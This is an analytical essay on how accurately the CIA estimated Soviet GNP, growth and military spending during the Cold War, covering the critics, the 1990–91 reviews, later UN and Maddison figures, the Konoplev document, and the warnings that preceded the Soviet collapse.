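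| Total GNP | 26.8% | 53.4% | 37.8% |

The ratio of Soviet to American GNP was twice as high at dollar prices as at ruble prices. The breakdown of GNP was more informative than the total, because it showed that Soviet consumers were poor and that the Soviet military effort was close to the American one. Greenslade concluded that no policy question needed to depend on the total.

Presidents and senators quoted the total despite his advice. Some economists also objected to the mean. In 1960 Abraham Becker of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, argued that it did not correspond to any real price system and that the CIA should abandon it. Soviet economists favoured the dollar comparison, which made their country's economy look larger.

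Neither ratio fully accounted for differences in the quality of goods. In the early 1960s the CIA had only a few hundred pairs of prices. Analysts tried to match goods of similar quality, pairing an average Soviet suit with a poor American one, and they sometimes bought Soviet products and had American manufacturers appraise them. But they could not price variety or service. Greenslade wrote that a pound of ground beef counted the same whether the shop offered air conditioning and soft music or flies and an endless queue. For doctors and teachers, the analysts compared wages, which assumed that a Soviet doctor's work was worth as much as an American's. These problems mostly made the Soviet economy look too large.

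### What the CIA reported about growth

In the late 1950s the CIA expected the Soviet Union to catch up quickly with the United States. Allen Dulles, the Director of Central Intelligence, told a congressional committee in 1959 that Soviet industry might keep growing at 8 or 9 percent a year. If it did, he said, the gap between the two economies would be "dangerously narrowed" by 1970 unless American industry grew faster. In June 1960 *The New York Times* reported a CIA forecast that Soviet output would rise 80 percent in ten years, or about 6 percent a year. The agency later estimated that Soviet GNP rose about 62 percent in the 1960s.

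The CIA's economists had made a longer and better forecast in December 1954, when they projected that Soviet GNP would grow by 4.2 percent a year from 1953 to 1975, or by 5.2 percent with more investment. In 1982 the agency estimated that GNP had grown by 5.1 percent a year. At that rate an economy triples in 22 years, while at 4.2 percent it grows to about two and a half times its original size.

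Talk of catching up faded after January 1964, when the CIA announced that Soviet growth had fallen from between 6 and 10 percent a year in the 1950s to less than 2.5 percent in 1962 and 1963. President Johnson sent a delegation to brief the European allies. The announcement overstated the lasting decline, because unusually bad weather had ruined harvests, and growth partly recovered. But the analysts had noticed the beginning of a real slowdown. In 1966, Greenslade told Congress that it was "now a well-known story" (Trachtenberg, *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War*, 2018).

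At first the CIA blamed the slowdown in Soviet growth mostly on a sharp rise in military spending, which Moscow could have reversed. By 1970 its analysts had abandoned that explanation and thought the cause was the way the economy grew.

Noren illustrates the agency's usual growth model with a case in which 1 percent more labour raises output by 0.75 percent and 1 percent more capital raises it by 0.25 percent. Suppose that the workforce grows 2 percent a year, capital grows 8 percent, and efficiency does not improve. Output then grows 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 8 = 3.5 percent. To keep capital growing at 8 percent, investment must also grow at 8 percent, so it takes a larger share of output every year and leaves less for consumers. Once that share stops rising, capital can grow no faster in the long run than output, and the growth rate g settles where

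g = 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × g

which gives g = 2 percent. Growth falls from 3.5 to 2 percent even though nothing has gone wrong.

Bergson was cautiously optimistic about Soviet growth in 1961, but he came to see a version of this argument as central to the Soviet problem. Only greater efficiency could solve it, and CIA analysts estimated that efficiency gains in Soviet industry had slowed from nearly 5 percent a year in 1954–60 to about 2 percent in 1961–63. In 1970 they suggested that returns to new investment were also falling, which would make the outlook worse.

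The later forecasts were gloomier, but some were still too high:

| Forecast | Period | Growth expected | Later CIA estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977, best case | To 1980 | 4% | 2.3% (1976–80) |
| 1977, best case | 1981–85 | 3–3.5% | 1.9% |
| 1979 | 1981–85 | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| 1982 | The 1980s | Less than 2% | 1.9% (1981–85) |

The analysts of 1977 had warned that growth would probably be slower than their best case. Noren calls the agency's medium- and long-term growth predictions "remarkably accurate", at least when compared with its own later estimates. But if false Soviet counts distorted both the predictions and the later estimates, the two could agree and still be wrong. Podvig found this kind of problem in the estimates of missile accuracy.

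The CIA was also sometimes too pessimistic. In March 1977 it predicted that Soviet oil production would peak no later than the early 1980s, at between 550 and 600 million tonnes a year, and then fall sharply. Production reached 616 million tonnes in 1983, dipped in 1985, and rose to 624 million in 1987 and 1988. The analysts correctly identified the industry's problems but underestimated Soviet oil reserves and Moscow's willingness to invest heavily in Siberia.

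### What it reported about size

The estimates of relative size changed less. In a 1970 paper, the CIA put Soviet GNP at about 48 percent of the American level in 1961 and 51 percent in 1969. At that pace, the Soviet Union would have needed roughly another century to catch up. In a 1984 paper, the figure was 49 percent for 1960, 58 percent for 1975 and 55 percent for 1983, so by then the agency thought the Soviet Union was falling further behind.

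New price data could also change the estimated ratio of Soviet to American GNP. In 1966 CIA economists marked Soviet output down for poor-quality durable goods and less productive health and education workers. They then put Soviet GNP in 1964 at "considerably less than half" of the American figure and thought even this was probably too high. In 1979, with a much larger sample of prices, their successors put the ratio for 1976 at 60 percent.

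CIA analysts repeatedly warned that the comparisons gave an upper bound on the true ratio. That was honest, but a reader told that 55 percent is a maximum still does not know whether the analysts would be surprised by 45 percent or by 25. Other people who quoted the number also tended to leave out the warnings.

### The charges

Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan made the most influential attack on the estimates. He wrote in 1990 that for 40 years the United States had "hugely overestimated" the size and growth rate of the Soviet economy, and had gone into debt to arm against a country that was collapsing. In 1991 he wrote that the economy had turned out to be about a third the size economists had believed, and he proposed abolishing the CIA. He also claimed to have seen in 1979 that Soviet growth was coming to a halt, while the intelligence agencies "kept reporting that the economy was soaring!"

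Two émigré economists, Igor Birman and Vladimir Kontorovich, accused Western specialists more generally of missing the Soviet economy's decline. Birman wrote that people began talking about its problems only in 1981 or 1982, and Kontorovich wrote that specialists had failed to notice its falling growth rate.

Anders Åslund, an economist who followed Soviet reform, wrote that if the economy had really grown by nearly 2 percent a year in the early 1980s, there would have been little need for reform, and "Gorbachev's urgency would be incomprehensible". Herbert Meyer, an assistant to Director of Central Intelligence William Casey, had visited the Soviet Union and thought its growing shortages could not occur in an economy expanding as fast as the agency believed.

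The lowest estimates came from Soviet economists. A group of them visited Washington in the spring of 1990 and put their country's economy at 14 to 28 percent of the size of the American one. They believed it had probably been shrinking since the beginning of the 1980s, the Deseret News reported in an editorial that May. One of them said that official statistics overstated meat production by 100 percent.

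The CIA's reports contradict the charge that it failed to notice or report the slowdown in Soviet growth. Moynihan's description fits the late 1950s, but the agency announced the slowdown to the press in 1964. Director of Central Intelligence Stansfield Turner told Congress in June 1979 that a continued decline in Soviet growth was "inevitable through most of the 1980s". Moynihan published his own warning that November. Birman and Kontorovich were also wrong to claim that the CIA had missed or failed to report the slowdown.

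Åslund accepted that the CIA had reported growth of only about 2 percent, but he doubted that even this was possible. MacEachin, who ran the agency's Office of Soviet Analysis from 1984 to 1989, gives the main reply in *CIA Assessments of the Soviet Union*. GNP measures how much a country produces, not whether anyone benefits from it, so it can grow as an economy turns out more tanks, unsold shoes and half-finished buildings, even while the shops become emptier. In 1981 CIA analysts had described the Soviet consumer sector as "primitive, grossly unbalanced, and in massive disequilibrium", so they had seen much the same misery as Åslund.

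This shows that an economy can grow while shortages worsen, but not that the CIA's estimate of the growth rate was right. Charles Wolf, a RAND economist, later said that the CIA had persistently overestimated Soviet growth by "at least a couple of percentage points", which it could have done even while reporting that growth was slowing. If Wolf was right, the Soviet economy did not grow at all in the early 1980s.

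### The reviews of 1990 and 1991

Congress asked its audit office, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), to examine the estimates. Allan Mendelowitz, who directed its work on trade, energy and finance, gave senators a progress report on 16 July 1990, *Status of GAO's Review of Estimates of the Soviet Economy* (Mendelowitz, 1990). He said the main doubts about the method concerned poor Soviet statistics, differences in quality, private and illegal business that official figures missed, and shortages that official prices did not reflect. CIA analysts had already raised many of these problems. He could not say whether, on balance, errors made the growth figures too high or too low.

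The CIA refused to meet GAO's auditors, give them outside critiques of its method, or name the experts who had written them. It took the position that it briefed only its own oversight committees, though an agency publicly accused of gross error might have been expected to want an audit of its numbers. GAO therefore had to rely largely on published papers, which limited what it could find out.

The final report, GAO's *Soviet Economy* (1991), came out that autumn with three recommendations. If the CIA continued to estimate Soviet GNP, it should address the unsettled research questions, present its comparison with the United States as a range and explain how it calculated it, and collect new Soviet prices as soon as conditions allowed. GAO later closed all three recommendations without action, each time on the grounds that "the Soviet Union no longer exists."

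The House intelligence committee asked a panel of outside economists under James Millar to review the CIA's work. The panel read the reports, including some classified ones, and delivered its findings in November 1991. It judged most of the reports on Soviet growth and general economic conditions through 1988 "accurate, illuminating, and timely". The panel found it hard to believe that anyone who read the annual public reports could have thought they described a booming economy.

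The panel criticized the comparisons with the United States much more harshly. It called the dollar figures misleading and the geometric mean meaningless, as Becker had done in 1960. It also criticized the estimates of Soviet military spending, including its share of GNP. By the panel's reasoning, the CIA might have avoided the controversy if it had never published a ratio of Soviet to American GNP.

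Its case against the mean is stronger as a criticism of presentation than of economics. Greenslade had shown what the mean could signify, but a reader who saw "nearly 60 percent" could not tell how far apart the underlying dollar and ruble ratios were. MacEachin notes that they differed by more than 25 points. With a mean of 60 percent, a 25-point gap would put the ratios at about 49 and 74 percent.

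Comparisons between countries could also be badly wrong when analysts carelessly mixed methods. In its *World Factbook* for 1987, the CIA published figures showing output per head $100 higher in East Germany than in West Germany. One analyst had converted East German output into dollars by comparing prices, while another had used the market exchange rate for West Germany at a time when the dollar was unusually strong. In another publication that year, analysts used one method for both countries and found that output per head was 32 percent higher in West Germany.

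Becker returned to the dispute in a 1994 article that surveyed a wide range of views and methods and asked whether the CIA's work had been an "intelligence fiasco or reasoned accounting". MacEachin reads the article as implying that flaws in how the agency presented its work mattered more than flaws in its methods. At a later conference, Becker said that critics had mistaken GNP for a measure of how well people lived, and that abrupt changes in other CIA estimates had damaged trust. Although the émigrés' claim about the growth rate was wrong, he thought American specialists had paid them too little attention because the two groups distrusted each other.

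### Later measurements of size

The new prices that GAO wanted came from a United Nations programme that compares price levels and output across countries. The Soviet Union took part for the first time in 1990. Dikhanov, a World Bank economist, reports that the programme put Soviet output per head at 31.6 percent of the American level, compared with 42.5 percent in the CIA's estimate. The CIA's figures for that year imply that the Soviet population was about 15 percent larger than the American one, so the UN result puts total Soviet output at about 36 percent of the American level.

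Angus Maddison, a specialist in measuring national income, gave the growth estimates their most favourable review. In *Measuring the Performance of a Communist Command Economy* (1998), he found that the CIA's work had considerable merit, particularly on growth, and that its critics had been too harsh. But in figures he posted in 2009, the Soviet economy peaked at about 45 percent of the size of the American one around 1975. The CIA's estimate for that time was 58 percent.

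| Source | Year | Soviet output as share of US output |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1975 | 58% |
| Maddison, figures of 2009 | About 1975 | 45% |
| CIA | 1990 | 49% |
| Comparison through Hungary and Austria | 1990 | About 40% |
| UN programme | 1990 | About 36% |
| Wolf | Not given | 30% at most |
| Soviet economists | 1990 | 14–28% |

The row for Hungary and Austria links a 1985 comparison of the Soviet Union with Hungary to a 1985 comparison of Austria with the United States, which Dikhanov extended to 1990. He attributes part of the difference between this estimate and the UN figure to the UN programme's adjustment for less productive service workers. Judged by these two results, the CIA's ratio for 1990 was about 21 to 35 percent too high. Maddison's figure implies an error of 29 percent for 1975. If the CIA had been too high by a factor of three, as Moynihan charged, the true ratio for 1990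 would have been about 16 percent.

The UN figure gives the CIA little support, since it lies roughly midway between the agency's estimate and the top of the Soviet economists' range. The CIA's estimate was even higher than that of Soviet statisticians when both are expressed as geometric means. The statisticians published a figure of 58 percent for 1987, but it was based on American prices. Dikhanov estimates that their geometric mean would have been about 45 percent, while the CIA's was 53 percent.

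The low end of the Soviet economists' range, 14 percent of American GNP, is hard to believe. It would put Soviet output per head at about 12 percent of the American level, in a country that supported one of the world's two largest military forces. Trachtenberg makes a similar argument against the claim that the Soviet Union was merely "Upper Volta with nuclear weapons", since Upper Volta, a poor West African country now called Burkina Faso, could never have built such forces.

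Differences in quality between Soviet and American goods probably explain much of the CIA's error. MacEachin concedes that the agency almost certainly failed to allow for them fully, though he thinks nobody has established how much this mattered. Noren thinks realistic adjustments would not have lowered a ratio of 50 percent to less than 40 percent. Forty percent is close to the Hungarian result but above the UN one. In 1989 the CIA checked its method by estimating Soviet GNP from physical indicators and got $5,360 a head for 1980, compared with $5,600 from price comparisons. Physical indicators also capture quality poorly, so the close match offers only limited reassurance.

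Giving a range, as GAO recommended, would have made the uncertainty clearer. But the dollar and ruble ratios alone would not have been reliable limits, because the poor quality of Soviet goods made both too high. For the mid-1970s the two ratios were roughly 49 and 74 percent, both above Maddison's 45 percent.

MacEachin argues that a more accurate ratio would probably not have changed the CIA's description of a slowing and badly run economy. It would have mattered more for judging the military burden on the country, because the same military effort takes a larger share of a smaller economy.

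Trachtenberg reviewed the estimates using CIA papers, academic work and newspapers from the mid-1960s to 1985, a period that earlier defenders of the agency had treated only briefly. He argues that analysts should be judged less on the exact ratio than on whether they understood what was wrong with the Soviet economy, and finds that they did, in some respects by the late 1960s. He also points out that any ratio depends on partly arbitrary assumptions, so even a better estimate would not be definitive. That is a good reason not to treat Maddison's 45 percent as the answer, but it doesn't excuse the CIA for usually quoting a single number.

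The size of the economy in 1990 also does not show how fast it had been growing. Maddison considered the CIA's growth series the best documented available, and Noren says scholars of Soviet economic history still prefer the agency's estimates, so later work often starts from the same numbers. Growth clearly slowed, but it is much harder to establish whether the economy was still growing slowly in the early 1980s, as the CIA believed, or had already begun to shrink, as the visitors from Moscow claimed.

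## Soviet military spending, where the true figure never arrived

The CIA also estimated the defence burden, the share of GNP that the Soviet Union spent on its armed forces. It could not rely on the published Soviet defence budget, which stayed between 17 and 18 billion rubles a year in the 1970s and early 1980s and was less than 3 percent of GNP in 1980. Harrison (2003), in *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?*, calls this "a transparent lie". The CIA's figure for 1980 was more than five times as high. Soviet officials later admitted that the old budget was false, but they never produced a total that outside specialists accepted.

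### From counting tanks to a share of GNP

The CIA ignored the published budget and built its estimate from the forces themselves:

1. Analysts counted, or estimated, everything the Soviet forces used or bought in a year, such as soldiers, missiles, ships and fuel.
2. They priced each item in dollars of a fixed year, such as 1970 or 1982, and added up the results.
3. They converted the total to rubles. Where they knew a Soviet price, they used it. Otherwise they multiplied the dollar value by an estimated ratio of ruble to dollar prices.
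4. They divided the ruble total by Soviet GNP.

The dollar total showed roughly what the United States would have to pay for the same forces. In 1977 Secretary of Defense Harold Brown called it the best single measure for comparing the two countries' efforts. But it priced Soviet conscripts, who earned very little, at American military wages, which is another case of the index number problem. The economist Franklyn Holzman objected for years that this made the Soviet effort look too large.

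The ruble total was meant to show what the forces cost the Soviet economy, and it depended heavily on the third step. In this invented example, a country buys the same 1,000 tanks in both columns, and only the analyst's idea of their ruble price changes:

| | Low ruble price | High ruble price |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks bought | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cost in dollars | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| Rubles per dollar | 0.5 | 1.25 |
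| Cost of tanks in rubles | 2 billion | 5 billion |
| Pay, fuel and upkeep | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Total military spending | 3 billion | 6 billion |
| GNP, including the tanks | 50 billion | 53 billion |
| Defence burden | 6% | 11% |

The estimated defense burden nearly doubles, although the army has no more tanks than before, because the country is less efficient at making them than the analyst had thought. Estimated GNP rises too, because it includes the tanks and the analyst has to value them the same way in GNP and in military spending.

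### The revision of 1976

Something close to this happened in May 1976, when the CIA published new ruble estimates. Noren gives the old and new figures, in 1970 prices:

| | Estimate of 1975 | Estimate of 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in 1970 | 29 billion rubles | 40–50 billion |
| Spending in 1975 | 34 billion rubles | 55–60 billion |
| Annual growth | 3% | 4–5% |
| Defence burden | Less than 8% | 11–13% |

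On these figures, estimated spending rose by about 40 to 75 percent, though people often call it a doubling. The estimated burden rose by rather more if the old estimate was well under 8 percent.

About 90 percent of the increase came from new information about Soviet prices and costs. The CIA said it had not discovered larger forces, and its estimate of what the forces would cost in dollars barely changed.

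The CIA attributed the change to "an unusually large body of new information", including a report that the Soviet Union had actually spent 50 billion rubles on defence in 1970. William T. Lee, a former CIA employee who became one of the agency's main critics, used this figure and several similar ones from defectors and secret sources as benchmarks. The CIA maintained that its work on prices would have led to the same revision without the report. Outsiders could not check this claim because the agency kept its prices and counts secret.

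A higher burden of military spending could mean that Soviet leaders were willing to sacrifice far more for military power than Washington had believed, or that their arms industry was inefficient and they had less room to expand it. Both could be true, but they point towards different policies. A politician who read only that the CIA had sharply raised its estimate of Soviet spending could easily have missed both and concluded that the Soviet Union had more weapons than previously thought.

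The revision dismayed the administration and Congress. David Chu, a senior Pentagon official, later told an outside panel advising the CIA that distrust of the estimates was growing, especially of the comparison with GNP. James Locher, of the Senate Armed Services Committee's staff, told the panel that senators objected to large shifts like the one in 1976. Noren regrets that confidence fell just as better technical collection was improving the estimates of Soviet forces. But the senators' objection was reasonable, because the CIA's move from less than 8 percent to as much as 13 in a single year showed that it had not understood how uncertain its first figure was.

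### The revision of 1983

After 1976 the CIA expected Soviet military spending to keep growing by 4 to 5 percent a year. In April 1981 a study drawing on more than 40 research projects concluded that spending would have to rise throughout the 1980s. The analysts had looked at the weapons under development and at what the Soviet military seemed to require, much as earlier estimators had worked out how many missiles Moscow needed.

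When the analysts reviewed their figures in 1982, they found that spending on new weapons had stopped growing. In 1983 the agency announced that this spending had been nearly flat since 1976 and that total military spending had grown much more slowly than it had thought.

This time the CIA mainly revised its estimate of the volume of weapons. It measured procurement in constant prices, so a flat line meant that the Soviet Union was not buying more each year, after allowing for differences between weapons. Before publishing, the agency carefully reviewed the physical estimates behind the spending figures. The result is consistent with the CIA's later finding that the forecasts of strategic forces from 1974 on had overestimated the pace of modernization.

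The new estimates came as President Reagan's military build-up was accelerating, and senior people in the CIA and the Defense Department resisted them. The published papers listed possible causes of the plateau, including technical delays, shortages of energy and materials, transport bottlenecks and perhaps a decision to spend less. A later draft argued that planners had most plausibly built the slowdown into the five-year plan for 1976–80. According to Noren, that draft "never saw the light of day". If the draft was right, Soviet leaders had chosen to restrain military spending while Team B was warning of a drive for superiority.

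Noren, who generally defends the CIA, writes that its analysis of Soviet military intentions "missed the boat" in the late 1970s. The mistake also affected the agency's 1982 economic projections, which assumed that military spending would grow by 4.5 percent a year. That left so little for the rest of the economy that the projections showed consumption per head falling after 1985.

### The rival estimates

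Harrison collected the competing figures for 1980, in the prices of that year:

| Source | Billion rubles | Share of GNP |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency (Pentagon) | 96–107 | 15.5–17.3% |
| William T. Lee | 93–106 | 15.0–17.1% |
| CIA | 94 | 15.2% |
| Dmitri Steinberg | 81 | 13.1% |
| Soviet budget as recalculated after 1989 | 49 | 7.9% |
| Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | 49 | 7.9% |
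| Soviet budget as published at the time | 17 | 2.8% |

Lee worked from published Soviet statistics. He took the total output of the machine-building industry, subtracted everything that seemed to go to civilian users, and assumed that most of the remainder was weapons. With this method, a small percentage error in either large number can become a much larger one in the remainder. If machinery output is 200 billion rubles and civilian use is 150 billion, the remainder is 50 billion. Overstating civilian use by 5 percent reduces the remainder to 42.5 billion, an error of 15 percent.

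Harrison gives one good reason to take the method seriously: a 1937 Soviet document shows that officials were afraid to publish figures that would let foreigners make this calculation.

The economist Steven Rosefielde stayed closer to the CIA's method. He began with its weapon counts, added or corrected some using Defense Intelligence Agency data, and applied Soviet prices from 1960. He disagreed with the CIA mainly about weapon quality. He thought that when new weapons cost more than old ones, the CIA attributed too much of the increase to hidden inflation and therefore missed real growth in Soviet military power.

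His spending total was close to the CIA's, yet he concluded that the Soviet Union had substantially overtaken the United States in military capability by the 1980s. Lee, by contrast, thought that the Soviet economy was already near the limit of what it could give the military, and that an arms control agreement would therefore hold back only the United States, which could still expand. Both men suggested that the CIA had colluded in Soviet disinformation, even though the agency's figure for 1980 fell within Lee's own range.

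The similar totals are not strong evidence that all three were right. Rosefielde shared many of the CIA's counts, and Lee and the CIA both knew of the secret report of 50 billion rubles for 1970. Steinberg's method was more independent. He assumed that the Soviet national accounts left out most military production, which nobody has confirmed, and tried to reconstruct the missing flows of money and goods.

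The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, a small unit under Andrew Marshall that compared American and Soviet power over the long run, argued for a broader definition of the burden that included costs an ordinary defence budget leaves out, such as preparing civilian factories for war and supporting the Soviet Union's allies. This is a reasonable way to assess what the Soviet leadership's ambitions cost the country, but it makes comparisons harder because every country has roads, airfields and factories that serve both soldiers and civilians. Harrison prefers the narrower international definition for that reason.

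Noel Firth and Noren, who had both worked for the CIA, defended its record in their 1998 history, *Soviet Defense Spending*. In his shorter account, Noren points out that by the early 1980s analysts had re-costed almost all Soviet weapons and carried out new studies of maintenance and military manpower. The agency also said that other evidence supported its results and that other intelligence services accepted them. This is a good defence of the counts, which satellites and other technical sources kept improving, but a weaker one of the prices, because photographs of weapons do not show what they cost to build.

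### What Soviet leaders knew

The papers of Vitalii Kataev, which Podvig also used to check missile accuracy, suggest that nobody in Moscow had the true figure for Soviet military spending. Most people had expected that someone did, and Soviet sources said that only two, three or four people had access to it. An essay from the Hoover Institution, which holds the papers, describes how the leadership tried to find a figure it could publish.

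Mikhail Gorbachev wanted Western governments to trust him in arms control talks, and in November 1986 the party's Central Committee agreed to more openness about military matters. The following April Oleg Beliakov, the Central Committee's secretary for the defence industry, suggested an "artificial formulation" in place of the actual sum of military spending. He suggested that the new number include the 20 billion rubles already published and compare suitably with Western spending as a share of GNP.

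Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the general staff, objected to disclosing the true total because he feared it would look too small. He expected that foreigners would not believe the Soviet Union matched the United States on so little money, and that countries buying Soviet arms would see how much profit they were paying. He also thought rumours of enormous military spending were useful because they gave Soviet citizens a reason for their low standard of living.

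Officials delayed for two more years. On 30 May 1989 Gorbachev announced a figure of 77.3 billion rubles for that year, or 8.4 percent of GNP. CIA analysts called it "a best effort for the present" but thought the real total might be 130 to 160 billion, or about 14 to 17 percent.

Much of the difference lay in the price of weapons. The armed forces paid their suppliers far less than the weapons cost to make, and the state covered the rest through subsidies scattered across the civilian budget. Steinberg, who interviewed Soviet statisticians and former defence managers in Moscow in 1990 and 1991, tried to add them up for 1988:

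| Weapons and equipment, 1988 | Billion rubles |
|---|---|
| What the military paid | 34.2 |
| Direct subsidies to the arms industry | 20.4 |
| Transfers from civilian production in the same industry | 3.8 |
| Subsidies from the industry's suppliers | 20.5 |
| Full cost | 78.9 |

By this calculation, each ruble in the defence budget bought weapons that cost 2.3 rubles to produce. Adding the hidden 44.7 billion to Gorbachev's total for the next year gives about 122 billion, not far below the CIA's range. Steinberg put the upper limit for 1989 at 133 billion.

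The recalculated Soviet figure for 1980 needs the same caution. Soviet insiders tied the recalculated series to Gorbachev's announcement, so it probably has the same gaps. The 1980 figure almost exactly matches the Stockholm institute's low estimate, but that does not necessarily mean the institute was right.

Harrison (2017) concludes in *Secrecy and State Capacity* that from Brezhnev's time onward Soviet leaders "had no clue" what they were spending on defence. Officials had hidden so many subsidies so well that nobody could quickly find them all. Gorbachev later wrote that when he came to power in 1985 he discovered a defence burden of 20 percent of GNP. Harrison found nothing in the later disclosures to support that number, and doubts that anyone would have given Gorbachev a figure as a share of GNP so early.

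### The Konoplev report

In 1991 or 1992 Peter Wiles, a British specialist on the Soviet economy, received an unsolicited photocopy of a document that seemed to give the true figure. Its thirteen typed pages were marked top secret, dated 7 January 1981, and bore the signature of B. V. Konoplev, the party chief of the Perm region, a centre of the arms industry. According to the document, the Soviet Union had spent 165.6 billion rubles on defence in 1980, over 50 percent more than even the Pentagon's highest estimate.

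Wiles and Harrison thought at first that the document was probably genuine. Wiles decided not to circulate it widely for ten years unless other evidence turned up, and Harrison published it after Wiles died. Excluding items that international rules do not count as military spending lowers the total to 138 billion rubles, which is still 22 percent of GNP, compared with 23 percent for Germany in 1939.

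The figures are suspiciously neat. Spending rises by exactly 6.36 billion rubles in each of three consecutive years. Over five years, maintenance of the forces takes exactly 40 percent of the total, weapons 25 percent, and research and construction 10 percent each. Real spending never follows a plan so closely. Harrison considered two innocent explanations. The Defence Ministry may have divided up its money by fixed rules, or it may have refused to give Konoplev's staff more than rough percentages, which the staff then converted into rubles. He thought the second more likely.

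The Konoplev report also puts the extra money in the wrong categories. If the usual account of hidden subsidies is right, a truthful report should show much higher spending on weapons than the official 1989 budget. Instead, weapons average 37 billion rubles a year, against 35 billion in the budget, while maintenance averages 59 billion, against 21 billion. Julian Cooper, another specialist, wondered whether someone had calculated the figures from American prices, which would make soldiers look expensive and machinery cheap, but nothing in the report indicates this.

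Harrison scored the document out of ten on each of four tests, giving it seven for the physical copy, six for completeness, eight for its resemblance to other official papers and zero for support from other evidence. He wrote that the total, 21 out of 40, was about what one would get by tossing a coin. He suspended judgement in 2003, and when he returned to Soviet military spending in 2017 he did not use the document's figures. The case against those figures is strong even if the document is genuine, because they could still have been invented.

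### Reviewing an estimate that has no true value

The missing total may not exist, even in the closed archives. Many files are still inaccessible, and Harrison (2001) noted that the military records after 1941 and the KGB and presidential archives were largely closed. But if no Soviet office ever added up the subsidies, opening the files would give historians only the components of the total.

Reviewers would have to choose a definition of military spending and a set of prices. Two former Soviet officials, Iurii Masliukov and Evgenii Glubokov, listed items that most countries leave out of their defence accounts, such as investment in arms factories and stockpiles for wartime production. Including them would raise the official defence burden for 1989 from 8.6 to 10 percent of GNP. Counting the weapons at full cost would raise it much further. The CIA's own late estimates, at 1982 prices, put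 the burden at 14 to 16 percent in every year from 1960 to 1990, and prices from an earlier year would make it slightly lower. These figures differ partly because they rest on different definitions and prices.

A reviewer can still rule out some figures. The Soviet government itself admitted that the published 3 percent was false. The claim of a burden above 20 percent, on a narrow definition, rests on an unsupported remark by Gorbachev and an unauthenticated document.

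The counts can also be checked, at least for weapons that appear in treaty declarations or in collections such as Kataev's. If a count was right and the estimated burden later changed, the error was in the prices. The 1976 revision is therefore good evidence that the CIA had misunderstood the Soviet arms industry, but not that it had underestimated Soviet forces.

Trends in spending are easier to test than levels. In the invented example, if the country buys 1,000 tanks in 1976 and 1,000 in 1982, procurement growth is zero at either ruble price, because the price multiplies both years equally. The 1983 finding therefore does not require knowing what a Soviet tank cost, but it does depend on how analysts adjust for improvements in the tanks, so Rosefielde could reasonably have disputed it.

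The CIA's forecasts of Soviet military spending can be checked against its own later measurements, even without a true total. From 1977 to 1982 the agency predicted that spending would keep growing at 4 to 5 percent a year or more. By its later measurements, growth had slowed before the first of those predictions, so the agency had misjudged the current trend as well as the future one.

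## Whether the estimates foresaw the Soviet collapse

The date of the Soviet Union's end is known, unlike the amount it spent on its forces. Hardliners tried and failed to seize power in August 1991, the leaders of Russia and two other republics agreed in December to dissolve the union, and it ceased to exist on December 31. Yet reviewers have reached opposite conclusions about whether American intelligence foresaw the collapse.

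Senator Moynihan said in 1992 that the CIA had "failed in its single, overriding defining mission", and the journalist David Wise wrote of a "flat-out failure" to predict the collapse. In their 1995 National Interest article *The CIA Vindicated*, Berkowitz and Richelson quoted these charges and replied that the agencies "did not fail to predict the Soviet collapse".

### Warnings of decline, 1977 to 1988

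By the late 1970s CIA analysts were asking what slower growth would do to Soviet politics. In August 1979 they wrote that consumer discontent would probably not threaten the state in the short run but could have "severe political consequences" later. They pointed out that economic and national grievances had already combined to produce large demonstrations in the Baltic republics and Ukraine.

In 1980 Stansfield Turner, the CIA's director, told Congress that Soviet leaders could not "muddle down" forever. He thought the economy might look so dismal by the mid-1980s that a new leadership would try structural reform. That was a good forecast of what Mikhail Gorbachev attempted after he took power in March 1985. MacEachin reprints these passages in his 1996 defence of the CIA's record.

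The agencies did not jointly examine the full range of Soviet internal problems until November 1985, when Robert Gates, then chairman of the NIC, sent the White House a draft estimate on them to help President Reagan prepare for a meeting with Gorbachev. In his cover note, now in the Reagan Library's *Matlock Chron November 1985 (7)* (1985), Gates wrote that the agencies had not done this before. He expected some of them to object that the draft exaggerated Soviet difficulties.

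In the final text, the agencies judged that "over the next five years, and for the foreseeable future", the Soviet Union's troubles would not challenge the Kremlin's political control or threaten the economy with collapse. They also wrote that they could not rule out a serious threat to the regime "at some unforeseeable future time".

In its own papers, the CIA gradually became more pessimistic. In April 1986 its analysts expected no fundamental challenge to the regime in the 1980s. In July 1987 they wrote that the party "could well" reverse course and discard Gorbachev if it suspected that reform was getting out of control. That November, in a joint estimate, the intelligence agencies thought his reforms might change Soviet institutions more than anything since the late 1920s.

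*Gorbachev's Economic Programs* (1988), another joint estimate from the CIA, forecast no substantial economic improvement for five years. It said there was "some chance" that Gorbachev's economic programmes would not survive. It warned of a conservative retreat from reform but did not suggest that the country might break up.

### The estimates of 1989 to 1991

The CIA later released the main texts from the final years. Fischer, in *At Cold War's End*, a 1999 collection by a CIA historian, summarizes the two from 1991:

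| Date | Text | Period covered | Main judgment | Other outcomes left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1989 | CIA paper | Up to 25 years | Continuing unrest and pressure for a crackdown | Revolution, a hard-right takeover or the gradual loss of republics |
| November 1989 | Joint estimate | Two years | Turmoil manageable, reform continues | A crackdown (less likely); revolution, perhaps with many republics breaking away (far less likely) |
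| November 1990 | Joint estimate | One year | "Deterioration short of anarchy", close to even | Anarchy, military intervention or recovery, each 1 in 5 or less |
| April 1991 | CIA memorandum | Not fixed | The Soviet system is breaking down | A coup attempt, which would probably fail |
| July 1991 | Joint estimate | Five years | The Communist Party will probably lose power | Four scenarios without odds, including a violent breakup and a hard-line coup |

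A single senior analyst drafted the September 1989 paper, which the CIA described as speculative. The analyst thought that Gorbachev's power "looks secure" for the time being but that his long-term chances were "doubtful at best", and expected that any crackdown on national movements would most likely come in the Baltic region. In January 1991 Soviet forces killed demonstrators in Lithuania and Latvia.

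Two months after that paper, the agencies let their readers see that they disagreed. Most considered Gorbachev relatively secure for the next two years and expected the regime to blunt the Baltic drive for secession. John Helgerson, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, dissented. He saw "a significant chance" that Gorbachev, if he stayed in power and refrained from repression, would "progressively lose control of events" within those two years. Lithuania declared independence four months later.

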